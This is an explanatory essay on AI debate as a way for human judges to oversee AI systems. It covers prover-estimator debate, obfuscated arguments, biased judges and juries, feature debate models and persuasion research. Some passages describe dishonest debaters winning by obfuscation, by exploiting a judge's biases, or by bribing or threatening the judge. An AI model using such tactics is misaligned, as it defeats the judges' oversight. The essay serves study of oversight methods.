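Under the doubly-efficient protocols of 2023, the honest debater no longer had to do an exponential amount of work. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that obfuscated arguments return in natural extensions of those protocols, where the debaters break a problem into subproblems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changed what the honest opponent has to do.

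One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each smaller claim is true, not find a false one. The prover must then pick an estimate it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues in the same way on that claim until it reaches something the judge can decide.

In the argument with 1,000 steps, the estimator could give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, which is too low to establish the conclusion. To rescue the argument, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are wrong. It cannot do so if, like the estimator, it doesn't know where the flaw is, and this is the same ignorance that made the original trick work.

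The protocol protects true answers less well. A dishonest estimator could give the same 99.9% to every step of a sound argument. Each estimate would be only a tenth of a percentage point too low, which may be too small an error for the prover to demonstrate, but together the errors would defeat the argument. The guarantee for true answers therefore requires stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. An argument supported by several independent lines of evidence could meet this condition, but a long argument that depends on every step would not.

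Some honest arguments look like such chains. Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two physics answers, and each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. Prover-estimator debate may therefore stop a liar from winning with an obfuscated argument but still leave some true answers without a winning defense. UK AISI lists a trial with human participants among the experiments still to do and warns that researchers may be unable to prove that their protocols are stable.

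### Biased judges and juries

Even if debaters can deal with obfuscation, the judge still has to decide the last small claim correctly. Irving and Askell describe debate as amplifying the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who is willing to correct a bias once someone points it out can become less biased through debate. But a judge who is happy to hear the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it, and the debater who does best with that judge may be quite malicious.

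If this is right, debate helps judges above a certain level of ability and misleads those below it. Irving and Askell call this threshold an intuition and say it could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. In 2019 they did not know whether people were above or below it.

Adding judges similarly amplifies their tendency to be right or wrong. If independent judges are each usually right, a majority vote is more reliable than a single judge. But if each of nine independent judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time.

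In his 2025 post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes a partial remedy. Suppose people answer no more than 1% of ordinary questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. His protocol would let the debater attacking a claim overrule the judge on up to 1% of such questions. With ideal debaters, a claim then wins only if the case for it holds up whichever answers the opponent overrules. An argument that depends on a few mistaken judgments would fail because the opponent could reverse them.

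A reader of the post raised the serious objection that all the judgments bearing on one narrow question may make up far less than 1% of ordinary questions, so the opponent could overrule every one of them and defeat a true claim. One participant in the discussion suggested raising the permitted share until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it a little. That would set the share by what is practical rather than what is safe, and the participant conceded that the option "isn't amazing".

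Another possible remedy is a jury whose members make different mistakes. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) recommends this, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues). Voudouris and colleagues argue that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. They predict that a larger jury will not help if its members share a bias.

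Carro and colleagues tested the proposal with panels of model judges. They instructed some judges to start from a true belief about a topic and others from a false one, showed them a debate, and then had them deliberate. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. Wrong answers were thus more persuasive than right ones, although the judges given false beliefs may have held them more firmly.

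Diverse panels of seven reversed the pattern. Minority judges with the right answer gave it up 11.1% of the time, and those with the wrong answer corrected it 27.8% of the time. These panels mixed both models and personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. The debaters also argued for statements the experimenters had assigned, whereas a debater trained to win could look for claims that even a diverse jury wrongly agrees on.

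## The view that it depends on what the judge can check

Each view may be right about a different kind of question. The judge should choose the correct answer if a debater who knows it can show that it is correct, but if nobody can show this, the judge has to rely on prior beliefs and cues. Psychologists studying how groups solve problems made much the same distinction decades before anyone proposed AI debate.

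### When one correct member is enough

Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues found that how a group turns its members' separate answers into a joint one depends on the task. In a 1986 paper quoted by Trouche and colleagues, Laughlin and Ellis describe problems with "a demonstrably correct answer within a verbal or mathematical conceptual system." On these problems, one member with the right answer usually convinces the others, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins." Nobody can demonstrate an answer on matters of judgment, such as how much compensation someone should get for losing a finger, and the group usually adopts what most members already thought ("majority wins").

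The "truth wins" and "majority wins" patterns lead to very different results when few people know the answer. Suppose 20% of people can solve a problem alone, and they form random groups of five. About 67% of groups contain at least one solver (1 − 0.8⁵), so about 67% would be right if truth wins. Only 6% contain three or more solvers, so if the majority wins, a group would do worse than one person picked at random.

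In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) compared different kinds of question by putting them to 1,958 visitors at a science festival in 11 French towns. The visitors first thought alone, then talked to the people sitting around them. On the puzzle about Paul and Linda, the share with the right answer rose from 12% to 84%, although no group had started above 17%. On a version of the bat-and-ball problem, it rose from 41% to 91%.

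Other visitors estimated how many elevators the Empire State Building has. They could argue about the answer, which is 73, but could not demonstrate it, and their average error fell only from 55 to 48 after discussion. For the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup, the average error fell from 96 to 52, mostly because extreme guesses moved toward the middle. The average of each group's guesses came no closer to the truth overall. Discussion can therefore help even when no one can demonstrate the answer, but less reliably.

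A group may follow the wrong person even when someone could demonstrate the answer. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when that partner was right, but 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer when the more confident partner was wrong.

One reason may be that nobody hears the right answer. Trouche and colleagues cite a finding from Aramovich and Larson's *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* (2013) that people who alone had the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves because they lacked confidence. Aramovich and Larson also warn that few studies have observed how often correct members demonstrate their solutions. A debate with assigned sides removes this obstacle, because somebody has to speak for each answer.

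Groups may also be better at rejecting wrong answers than at recognizing right ones. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) gave rule-finding problems to groups of four and to sets of four people working alone. The groups matched the second-best individual at finding correct rules and the best individual at rejecting implausible ones. This makes sense, because one counterexample can refute a rule, while no number of examples proves it. If the same holds for debate, judges should recognize the refutation of a wrong answer more easily than the defense of a right one.

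### What a demonstration requires of a judge

Laughlin and Ellis gave four conditions for an answer to count as demonstrable. The group's members must share a system of concepts for the problem and have enough information to solve it. Those who are wrong must understand the system well enough to recognize a correct solution, and the member who is right must have "sufficient ability, motivation, and time" to demonstrate it.

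In a debate, the judge takes the place of the members who don't yet have the answer. On the Pashkov question, the judge and the debaters shared a system because they all accepted that the story's text settled the matter. They might not share one in a debate about whether a tax is fair. The judge had enough information once a debater quoted the passage about the stolen invoice, and needed only ordinary reading skills to understand it. In the debate about the coldly logical narrator, the judge saw the line about the tear but didn't recognize it as decisive.

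Debate also gives the honest side a motive to demonstrate the truth, since it wins only by convincing the judge. A consultant assigned the wrong answer has the opposite motive. It is less certain that an honest debater will have the ability and time to demonstrate the truth. They may be unable to find the false step in an obfuscated argument, or to explain it in short turns. The judge also faces a difficulty that most groups don't, because a debater trained to win has a motive to keep arguing even after seeing the mistake, while a group member can concede.

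### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out how much of an argument a listener has to check in a simplified debate, which Laughlin and Ellis had not specified. Two debaters who know everything about the world each name an answer, then take turns presenting arguments. The winner is the one whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief. Kovařík and Carey rate a debate design by how far the winning answer is from the truth when both sides play as well as possible, and they call a debate truth-promoting if that distance is zero.

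Their main example is feature debate. The world is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the answer depends on some of them. Each argument reveals the value of one feature. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never lie about a value, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, but hears only 2*N* arguments, *N* from each side. This judge ignores confidence and style, so a wrong verdict can come only from features the debaters don't reveal.

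As a made-up example, suppose a used car is worth buying if at least three of four parts are sound: the engine, the brakes, the gearbox and the tires. As far as the judge knows, each part is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Five of the 16 possible combinations have at least three sound parts, so the judge starts out thinking there is a 31% chance that the car is worth buying. In fact only the tires are faulty, so the right answer is to buy.

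When each side gets one argument, the debater for buying reveals that the engine is sound, and the judge's estimate rises to 50%. The opponent then reveals that the tires are faulty. The brakes and gearbox must now both be sound, so the estimate drops to 25%. Both debaters told the truth and the judge made no arithmetic error, but the judge is further from the right answer than before the debate. If the debaters could name any probability as their answer, both would do best to say 25%, which is 75 points from the truth.

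With two arguments per side, the debaters have to reveal all four parts, so the selective debater can't hide any of them, and the judge reaches 100% for buying.

The judge in this model treats the revealed features as though nobody had selected them. A more suspicious judge would realize that one side looked for a sound part and the other for a faulty one. If each side picks at random among the parts that suit it, this judge learns only that the car has one, two or three sound parts. The chance that it has three is then 4 in 14, or about 29%, so suspicion barely helps, because the judge still lacks the facts.

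### How many arguments are enough

Kovařík and Carey prove that *N* arguments per side are enough if the answer depends on at most *N* features, since the honest debater can reveal them all without the opponent's help. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as possible.

Some questions put the honest debater at a particular disadvantage. If the car is worth buying only when every part is sound, the honest debater has to go through all the parts, while the opponent can use its turns to describe the paint. If the judge also started out thinking that each part was very unlikely to be sound, the judge would still be nearly certain that the car is bad after hearing about all but one of the parts.

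Other debates stay undecided until the end. Suppose the debate is about whether a lamp is on, and flipping any one of several switches changes the answer. While the judge doesn't know the position of one switch, the probability that the lamp is on remains 50%, however many other positions the debaters reveal. A judge who expects most switches to be down would instead be confident after every argument, and would change sides each time a debater revealed a switch that was up.

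A debater can also stall by raising objections that take time to answer. The debater arguing against the car might reveal that the manufacturer recalled it, and the honest debater would have to spend a turn showing that a garage had already made the repair. Unlike the honest side in an obfuscated argument, the honest debater here knows exactly what is wrong with the objection. But if one objection takes several turns to answer, the judge may run out of patience before the answer is complete.

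Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order to detect such failures. If optimal debaters leave the judge at 30% in one order and 80% in the other, the most persuasive answer can be at least 25 points from the truth. But the verdict may be wrong even if it is the same in both orders. In the car debate with one argument per side, the judge ends at 25% whoever speaks first.

### Independent evidence and small pieces of information

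Debate works better in the model when each argument is an independent clue about the same fact, like different people's answers to a questionnaire. Each clue then multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever else the judge has heard.

Suppose a judge starts with even odds. The correct side has three clues that each multiply the odds in its favor by 4, and the other side has one striking clue that divides them by 8. All four clues together make the odds 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. After each side presents one clue, the odds are 1 to 2, and the judge gives the correct side only a 33% chance. The other side then has no clues left, so the judge's estimate rises to 67% after the correct side's second clue and to 89% after its third.

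Speaking order makes no difference here, and each side does best by choosing its strongest clues. If both sides also present their strongest clues first, none of a side's remaining clues can be stronger than the last one it gave. The judge can therefore stop once the losing side has too few turns left to catch up. The guarantee depends on the clues being independent. Three witnesses who all read the same newspaper article provide little more evidence than one, and a judge who counted them as three would be overconfident.

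Kovařík and Carey also consider a judge with limited bandwidth, who cannot take in a whole feature at once. An argument might reveal which city someone lives in, but not the address. In the model, each argument halves the range in which a feature's value can lie. Debate still gives approximately correct answers if some features matter much more than others in a known way. The first feature may account for up to half of the largest possible difference in the answer, the second for up to a quarter, and so on.

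Either debater can then use its turns to narrow down whatever matters most. Kovařík and Carey's proof limits the error to at most about 19% of that largest difference after 10 rounds and about 0.6% after 55, so the judge can stop long before hearing everything. This would not work for a contract in which one clause on page 90 reverses the meaning of all the others.

Real debates could go better than feature debates because debaters can make broad claims and the judge can hold them to what they said, as in the game about the hidden photograph. Kovařík and Carey mention that real debates could also go worse if the judge starts with inaccurate probabilities, or if a debater tries to bribe or threaten the judge, which can work even if the debater can't keep the promise or carry out the threat.

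### Predictions on which the three views differ

| Question | Truth has the advantage | Persuasiveness wins | It depends on what the judge can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does judge accuracy rise when both debaters become more skilled? | Yes, because the honest side exposes more flaws | No, and it falls if liars gain more from skill | Only if skill helps bring the dispute down to something the judge can check |
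| Does debate still help when the judge can see the evidence? | Yes, because the judge may still miss flaws in the reasoning | Little, because the judge no longer needs debaters to supply the facts | Yes, if a debater finds an error that the judge missed but can confirm |
| Do cues still sway verdicts after a rebuttal? | Very little | Yes | Mainly on points the judge cannot check |
| Does training debaters to win raise judge accuracy? | Yes | No, it lowers it | It raises accuracy on checkable questions and may lower it on others |

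A better test is to make one debater more skilled at a time and see whether the honest or the dishonest one gains more. When both debaters improve equally, judges can become more accurate even if only the style has improved, so a rise in accuracy alone would not settle whether judges reward correct arguments or persuasive ones.

In experiments with visible evidence, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the critic classifies answers better than the judge and the judge verifies the critic's claims. This closely fits the view that the outcome depends on what the judge can check.

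Under this view, a weaker judge can sometimes benefit more than a stronger one. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, an extra rebuttal helped a weakened judge more than the standard judge, and raised its accuracy almost to the level the standard judge reached without the extra rebuttal. A judge who cannot solve a problem may still be able to check a solution, so experimenters need to measure the two abilities separately.

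The conditional view is also the easiest to defend after the fact, because its supporters can call a question checkable if the correct side won and uncheckable if it lost. To test the view fairly, experimenters have to find out what the judge can check before they see the verdicts, for example by having the judge assess individual disputed steps, whose answers the experimenters know, without seeing the debate.

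## Whether better arguments persuade more in psychology experiments

The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, resembles the view that verdicts depend on what the judge can check. According to the model, people respond to the quality of arguments when they think hard about the issue and the arguments ("elaboration"), and to cues when they don't. If the model is right, a careful judge should be hard to win over with a bad argument.

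### Two routes to persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo call careful scrutiny the central route to persuasion. They call reliance on cues the peripheral route, where people use simple rules such as trusting an expert or believing what most others believe. O'Keefe (1995), in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, stresses that the two routes are the ends of a continuum and that people who think moderately hard can be expected to combine them.

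How hard people think depends on their motivation and their ability. They are more motivated when the issue affects them personally or when they generally enjoy thinking. They are better able to think about the issue when they know something about it and nothing distracts them. Central processing needs both motivation and ability. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* gives the example of jurors who want to reach the right verdict but cannot follow an expert witness's jargon, so they go by the witness's credentials or confidence. The judge of an AI debate is often in the same position. Paying judges for accuracy may motivate them, but it doesn't give them the knowledge they lack.

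O'Keefe argues that relying on cues can be rational. Nobody can examine every question closely, and someone who can't assess the evidence on a drug does well to listen to a pharmacologist. This defense works less well for AI debate, because a judge can't use expertise to choose between two equally expert copies of the same model. The remaining cues, such as fluency or length, may be less closely connected with the truth.

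Distraction usually makes a strong message less persuasive, because it interrupts the favorable thoughts the message would have produced. But it can make a weak message more persuasive by interrupting the listener's objections. A debater with a weak case may therefore gain from anything that breaks the judge's concentration.

Psychologists disagree about whether people stop relying on cues when they think carefully about arguments. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, cues matter less as scrutiny increases. In a rival theory, Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, people can weigh arguments and respond to cues at the same time, so a judge might consider every argument and still be swayed by a confident tone. Kruglanski and Thompson argued in 1999 that both are the same process. They pointed out that the early experiments had used long, complex arguments and short, simple cues. When the cue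 was itself complex, such as an expert's several-page résumé, it swayed only people who were thinking hard.

### The standard experiment

In a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 145 undergraduates heard a speech in favor of making students pass a comprehensive exam. Half learned that the exam might begin the following year, when it would affect them, and the other half that it might begin in ten years. Some heard strong arguments and others weak ones. The experimenters also attributed the speech either to a Princeton professor or to a local high-school student.

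Students who expected to face the exam were persuaded by strong arguments and paid little attention to who was speaking. Students who would have graduated by then agreed with the professor and largely ignored the quality of the arguments. In a related 1984 experiment, uninvolved students were more persuaded when they received more arguments, almost regardless of how good the arguments were. Adding weak arguments did not persuade the involved students.

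Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis combined 134 effects from experiments that compared strong and weak arguments when people thought about them more or less carefully. According to Simply Psychology, strong arguments had a bigger advantage when people thought carefully, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. The pattern was weaker in studies that measured attitudes both before and after the message. Participants' ratings of how strongly the experimenters had varied the conditions did not reliably predict the size of the effect.

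Caring about an issue does not always make people better judges of arguments about it. An earlier meta-analysis, *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989), separated three kinds of involvement. When an issue affected people's practical interests, as the exam did, involved people were more persuaded by strong arguments and, less consistently, less persuaded by weak ones. When an issue touched their enduring values, involved people were harder to persuade. When people cared how others would see their opinion, they were slightly harder to persuade, perhaps because a moderate position is safer to defend in public.

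Someone judging a debate about abortion or arms control is likely to have the second kind of involvement. This may help the judge resist a clever falsehood, but it also makes the judge less likely to give up a mistaken belief when presented with a good argument.

### Strong by definition

Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong arguments by how people responded to them, not by any standard of logic. They asked people to think about various arguments and called an argument strong if it produced mostly favorable thoughts and weak if it produced mostly unfavorable ones.

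O'Keefe objected in 1990 that this makes the main result true by definition. In a passage quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), O'Keefe compares the result to the discovery that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." If careful listeners had not found the strong arguments more persuasive, the researchers would have concluded that they had picked the wrong arguments or that the listeners hadn't been careful, not that the theory was wrong.

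The experiments are still useful despite this objection. The definition guarantees that strong arguments will do well among people who think carefully. But the experiments also found that strong arguments lose their advantage among people who don't, and that students think harder about an exam they will have to take. The definition doesn't guarantee either finding, and Carpenter's meta-analysis supports both.

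Even these findings are hard to interpret when researchers have no separate measure of how carefully people think about a message. *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* describes the difference in persuasion between strong and weak arguments as one of the simplest indicators of how much people are processing a message. A researcher who relies on this indicator and also uses Petty and Cacioppo's definition is reasoning in a circle, because good arguments are then defined as those that careful people favor, and people count as careful if they favor good arguments.

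The claim that careful judges track quality may therefore mean only that they like the arguments other careful people liked. *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* (Hahn, 2020) makes the same point about pretests, which show that a group of people found an argument strong but not that they were right.

This problem of definition has practical consequences for AI debate, because training selects arguments much as a pretest does. A debater that tries many arguments and keeps those that win verdicts will end up with arguments that are "strong" in Petty and Cacioppo's sense, even if its answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues used a similar test to choose the rewritten speeches in their detective-story debates. People who expect persuasiveness to win would therefore predict that strong arguments succeed with attentive judges.

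### Likely or merely desirable

Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments may still have been better by independent standards, and O'Keefe thought they plainly were. In *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, two assessors answered a fixed set of critical questions about each of 18 arguments for the exam, nine strong and nine weak or very weak. One strong argument was that grades at Duke University had risen by 31% after it introduced such an exam, compared with 8% at similar schools without one. One of the questions was whether something else could explain the rise. About 3% of the answers counted against the strong arguments and 25% against the weak ones.

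*The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988) distinguishes an argument's *strength*, which is how likely the proposal is to have the stated consequence, from its *valence*, which is how desirable that consequence is. The strong arguments were that the exam would bring benefits such as higher starting salaries, while one of the weak ones was that it would make students more anxious. When Areni and Lutz asked people to rate the arguments on both qualities, the two sets differed only in valence.

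The Dutch researchers who did the 2002 analysis then ran an experiment that presented the same benefits with either strong or weak support. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read about a proposed oral exam, either at their own university the next year or at Leiden in about ten years. In the strong version, grades had risen by 34% at a university that introduced the exam. The weak version added that this university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials at the same time, which could explain the improvement. As evidence that the exam had improved teaching, the strong version cited the education ministry, while the weak version cited a teacher, who was not a neutral source.

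The weaker support made no detectable difference to the students' attitudes, even among those who expected to take the exam. Only two of the 302 thoughts the students wrote down mentioned the flaws. Only 15 students read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on attitudes. The thoughts are stronger evidence, because the researchers had used pilot tests to check whether people noticed the weaknesses.

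Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied both components and found that arguments with strong valence were more persuasive. Other researchers have used an even larger contrast in valence. Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, examined weak arguments from published experiments. Some referred to consequences that didn't matter to the participants, and others to undesirable consequences, which made them arguments against the proposal.

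This matters a great deal for debates about facts. Whether Pashkov wanted scapegoats doesn't depend on whether it would be good if he did. A judge of such a question has to assess how well the evidence supports the answer, which is the component people in these experiments noticed least. Their response to desirable consequences is therefore no reason to expect them to judge factual debates well.

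### Arguments that meet or break a rule

Researchers can avoid the circularity by choosing a standard for good arguments before they measure persuasion. Argumentation theorists have drawn up lists of critical questions for different types of argument. For an appeal to an expert, for example, one question is whether the person's expertise is in the relevant field.

Hahn favors a more general standard based on probability. An argument is worth something to the extent that its evidence is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

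odds after hearing the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that professors of game research endorse 80% of true claims about computer games and 20% of false ones. An endorsement from one of them multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four, so a reader who was 50% confident in the claim should become 80% confident. If professors of linguistics endorse true and false claims about games equally often, their endorsement should leave the reader at 50%. By the same reasoning, the statement that trials have found no side effects is no evidence of safety if nobody has run any trials, and is stronger evidence after ten trials than after one.

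People without training apply standards like these. In *Arguing about desirable consequences*, Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012) asked 235 people with no background in argumentation theory how far they accepted 30 claims. Each claim came with an argument from analogy, authority or consequences, and some of the arguments broke a rule for their type. The participants responded to most of the violations but not all. In interviews by Schellens, Šorm and colleagues, lay people also used general criteria from informal logic to explain why one argument was stronger than another.

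The results vary between countries. Hornikx and Hoeken found in 2007 that appeals to experts in the relevant field persuaded Dutch participants more than appeals to other experts, but they found no such difference among French participants. A later experiment used the same method with 237 Americans and 231 Britons, testing claims that people in a pretest had found neither probable nor improbable. For the claim that playing computer games improves people's sense of direction, the good statistical evidence was a study of 314 people in which 78% had improved, and the poor statistical evidence was a study of 46 people in which 35% had. The good expert evidence came from a professor of game research, and the poor expert evidence came from a professor of linguistics.

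The experimenters compared participants' acceptance of each claim with that of others who saw it without evidence. Across both countries, good evidence raised acceptance by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, and poor evidence raised it by 0.15 points, almost half as much. The British participants were clearly more persuaded by good evidence than by poor evidence, especially when the evidence was statistical. The difference among the Americans was not statistically significant.

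The Americans did notice the difference between the experts. When the experimenters asked whether each professor had enough expertise to make the claim, the Americans rated the relevant professors 3.68 out of five on average and the irrelevant ones 2.78. People may recognize a flaw when asked about it but otherwise give it little weight. A debate could help such judges because the opponent has a strong reason to bring up the flaw.

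A meta-analysis published with this experiment combined 26 comparisons involving 5,052 people and found that good arguments persuaded better than bad ones, with a correlation of about 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.25). If half of all readers accept a claim, a correlation of 0.20 means that about 60% accept it after a good argument and 40% after a bad one. An experiment comparing two groups of 30 readers would miss an effect of this size about two times in three, which makes the null result on attitudes at Nijmegen less surprising.

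This is better evidence that people respond to argument quality than the earlier experiments provided, because nobody chose the good arguments for their success in persuading people. But it isn't evidence that people respond to correctness, because each claim appeared with both good and poor evidence, so its truth was the same in both conditions. The experimenters had also made up the evidence. A professor of game research can endorse a false claim, and a debater may be able to find one who does. As Hahn notes, neither logic nor probability can establish whether an argument's premises are true. The same limit applies to cogency, which other researchers measure by asking experts for ratings.

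### Whether good conduct pays

Speakers can also argue well or badly in ways that have little to do with any single piece of evidence. They may state their conclusion openly or only hint at it, and they may answer objections or ignore them. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, brought together meta-analyses to find out whether the more honest-looking choices make speakers less persuasive. The table gives the average effect of each choice as a correlation with persuasion.

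| What the speaker does | Studies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| States the conclusion instead of leaving it out | 17 | 0.10 |
| States the conclusion specifically instead of in general terms | 18 | 0.10 |
| Names the sources of the evidence | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spells out the supporting arguments more fully | 18 | 0.14 |
| Raises opposing arguments and refutes them instead of ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 |
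| Raises opposing arguments without refuting them instead of ignoring them | 65 | −0.05 |

On average, fully explicit arguments were more persuasive, even though they might give listeners more to object to. Answering objections also helped. Explicit conclusions worked about equally well whether listeners agreed or disagreed at the start, and whether they were more or less educated. O'Keefe claims only that these basic habits don't generally get in the way of persuasion, not that good conduct always helps or that underhanded tactics never work.

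The effects are small, though, and a debater defending a wrong answer can do most of the same things, including stating its conclusion, quoting its sources and responding to objections. The studies of cited sources mostly used sources that listeners would respect, and the few that used poor sources gave inconsistent results. The effect in the last row may even put honest debaters at a disadvantage, because a debater who admits a real difficulty but can't resolve it will tend to persuade slightly less than one who doesn't mention it.

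In four experiments on political and health topics, *The paradox of argument strength* found that adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one made it less persuasive. People seemed to average the strength of the arguments instead of adding it up. A debater who lists every true point in favor of an answer could therefore do worse than one who gives only the best.

In *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006), O'Keefe described several cases where good conduct and persuasion may conflict. Patients view an operation more favorably if they hear that 90% of people survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Both statements are true and describe the same facts, so a rule against lying wouldn't stop either debater from choosing the more useful one. O'Keefe knew of little evidence that giving patients both figures would solve the problem. Describing the benefits of doing something can also have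 a different effect from describing the disadvantages of not doing it.

A campaign may also benefit from leaving its audience's mistakes uncorrected. Some studies suggest that people overestimate the dangers of smoking, and that those who perceive more danger are less likely to smoke, so correcting the mistake might produce more smokers. O'Keefe also discusses campaigns that persuade people they are able to exercise. These can work, but they may lead others to blame people for poor health that isn't their fault. That is an ethical problem rather than a flaw in the message's reasoning, so it has less bearing on how a judge reaches a verdict.

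Most of the experiments had no opponent who could, for example, correct the mistaken belief about smoking or restate the survival rate as a death rate. O'Keefe points out that theories of good argument usually involve at least two advocates, whereas an advertisement's audience hears only one and may know much less than the advertiser. Even a message that raised opposing arguments normally came from a single speaker, who chose which objections to mention and had the last word on them. The consultant in the Pashkov experiment handled the arrest of the Cubans this way.

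## What changes minds in online and public debates

Opponents reply to each other in online forums and public debates, unlike in most laboratory experiments on persuasion. Some forums and debates also record whose minds changed, and computational researchers have used these records to look for features that winning arguments share and to test how well a program can pick the winner.

### A forum that records changed minds

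Much of this research uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. Someone posts an opinion, explains the reasons for it in at least 500 characters, and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster responds with a delta (Δ) and explains what changed.

For *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected about 20,600 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015, containing 1.26 million posts and replies. They counted a delta only if the original poster awarded it. In active discussions, about 70% of original posters never awarded one.

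In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. The pattern also held among people taking part for the first time, so it doesn't seem to arise only because regular users see new posts sooner. Early challengers may raise the best objections first, leaving latecomers to repeat them.

Challengers who exchanged a few messages with the poster did better than those who replied only once. But in the 129 cases where a challenger wrote six or more replies, nobody earned a delta. An exchange usually becomes long only when the earlier replies have failed, so this result doesn't show that long exchanges make people more stubborn.

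People who had made more attempts to change someone's mind also had higher success rates. But Tan and colleagues found that challengers who had made at least 16 attempts did not become more successful over time. Frequent challengers therefore seem to have been more persuasive from the start, unless they improved but also took on harder cases. This is only weak evidence that practice wouldn't help an AI debater, which gets far more feedback in training than any of these challengers did.

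### Similar replies with different results

To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each winning reply with the losing reply from the same discussion whose vocabulary was most similar. They measured similarity by dividing the number of distinct words the two replies shared by the number that appeared in either, leaving out common words such as "the". For example, two replies with 40 and 60 distinct words that share 20 have a similarity of 20/80, or 0.25. They used 3,456 pairs to train a program and 807 to test it.

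In one pair, the poster believed people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they aren't reckless. One challenger asked who would decide what counts as reckless and how courts would assign blame after an accident. The other described driving at 65 miles per hour and coming up behind a car doing 40, with barely any time to react. The second reply, which was longer, earned the delta. Both objections are sensible, and neither is more correct than the other.

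Longer replies generally won more often. Winning replies also took a smaller share of their content words from the original post, and this difference in wording was the strongest predictor of winning. They used calmer language, more links and more hedges, such as "it could be the case", although longer replies have more room for hedges.

Choosing the longer opening reply in each pair predicted the winner about 60% of the time. A program that used the words in the replies was right 59.6% of the time, and one that measured how the replies overlapped with the original post was right 65.1% of the time. When Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, length no longer helped predict the winner, but overlap worked almost as well as before.

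The experiment can't show that wording matters more than substance, because the pairing was meant to keep what the challengers said roughly constant so that differences in how they said it would stand out. The overlap measure may also reflect substance, since a challenger who uses words the poster didn't use is often making a point the poster hadn't considered.

Predicting which posters would change their minds at all was harder. Human annotators who compared two posts did no better than chance. Given one poster who changed their mind and one who didn't, the best program would tell which was which only about 54% of the time.

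### Voters who already agree with a debater

On Debate.org, two users argued for and against a claim, usually over three or more rounds, and other users voted. Voters gave their own opinion before and after the debate. They also said which side had more convincing arguments, more reliable sources, better conduct, and better spelling and grammar, and the site turned these answers into points. Many users listed their politics, religion and positions on controversial issues in their profiles.

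Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 of these debates and 198,759 votes. They chose debates between people of different ideologies, such as a liberal and a conservative, and trained programs to predict which debater each voter would favor. They gave some programs only information on how closely the voter's ideology or opinions matched each debater's, and others only features of the language, such as length, politeness and rhetorical questions.

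| What the program predicted | Always guessing the more common winner | Prior beliefs | Language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who got more points, politics debates | 50.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 81.8% |
| Who got more points, all topics | 51.8% | 74.0% | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| Who changed the voter's mind, religion debates | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Who changed the voter's mind, all topics | 57.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 65.7% |

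Durmus and Cardie conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language. The table strongly supports this for the points voters awarded, but those voters included people who had not changed their minds. A conservative who gave a fellow conservative more points may have been loyal rather than persuaded. Among voters who did change their minds, prior beliefs and language predicted the winner about equally well.

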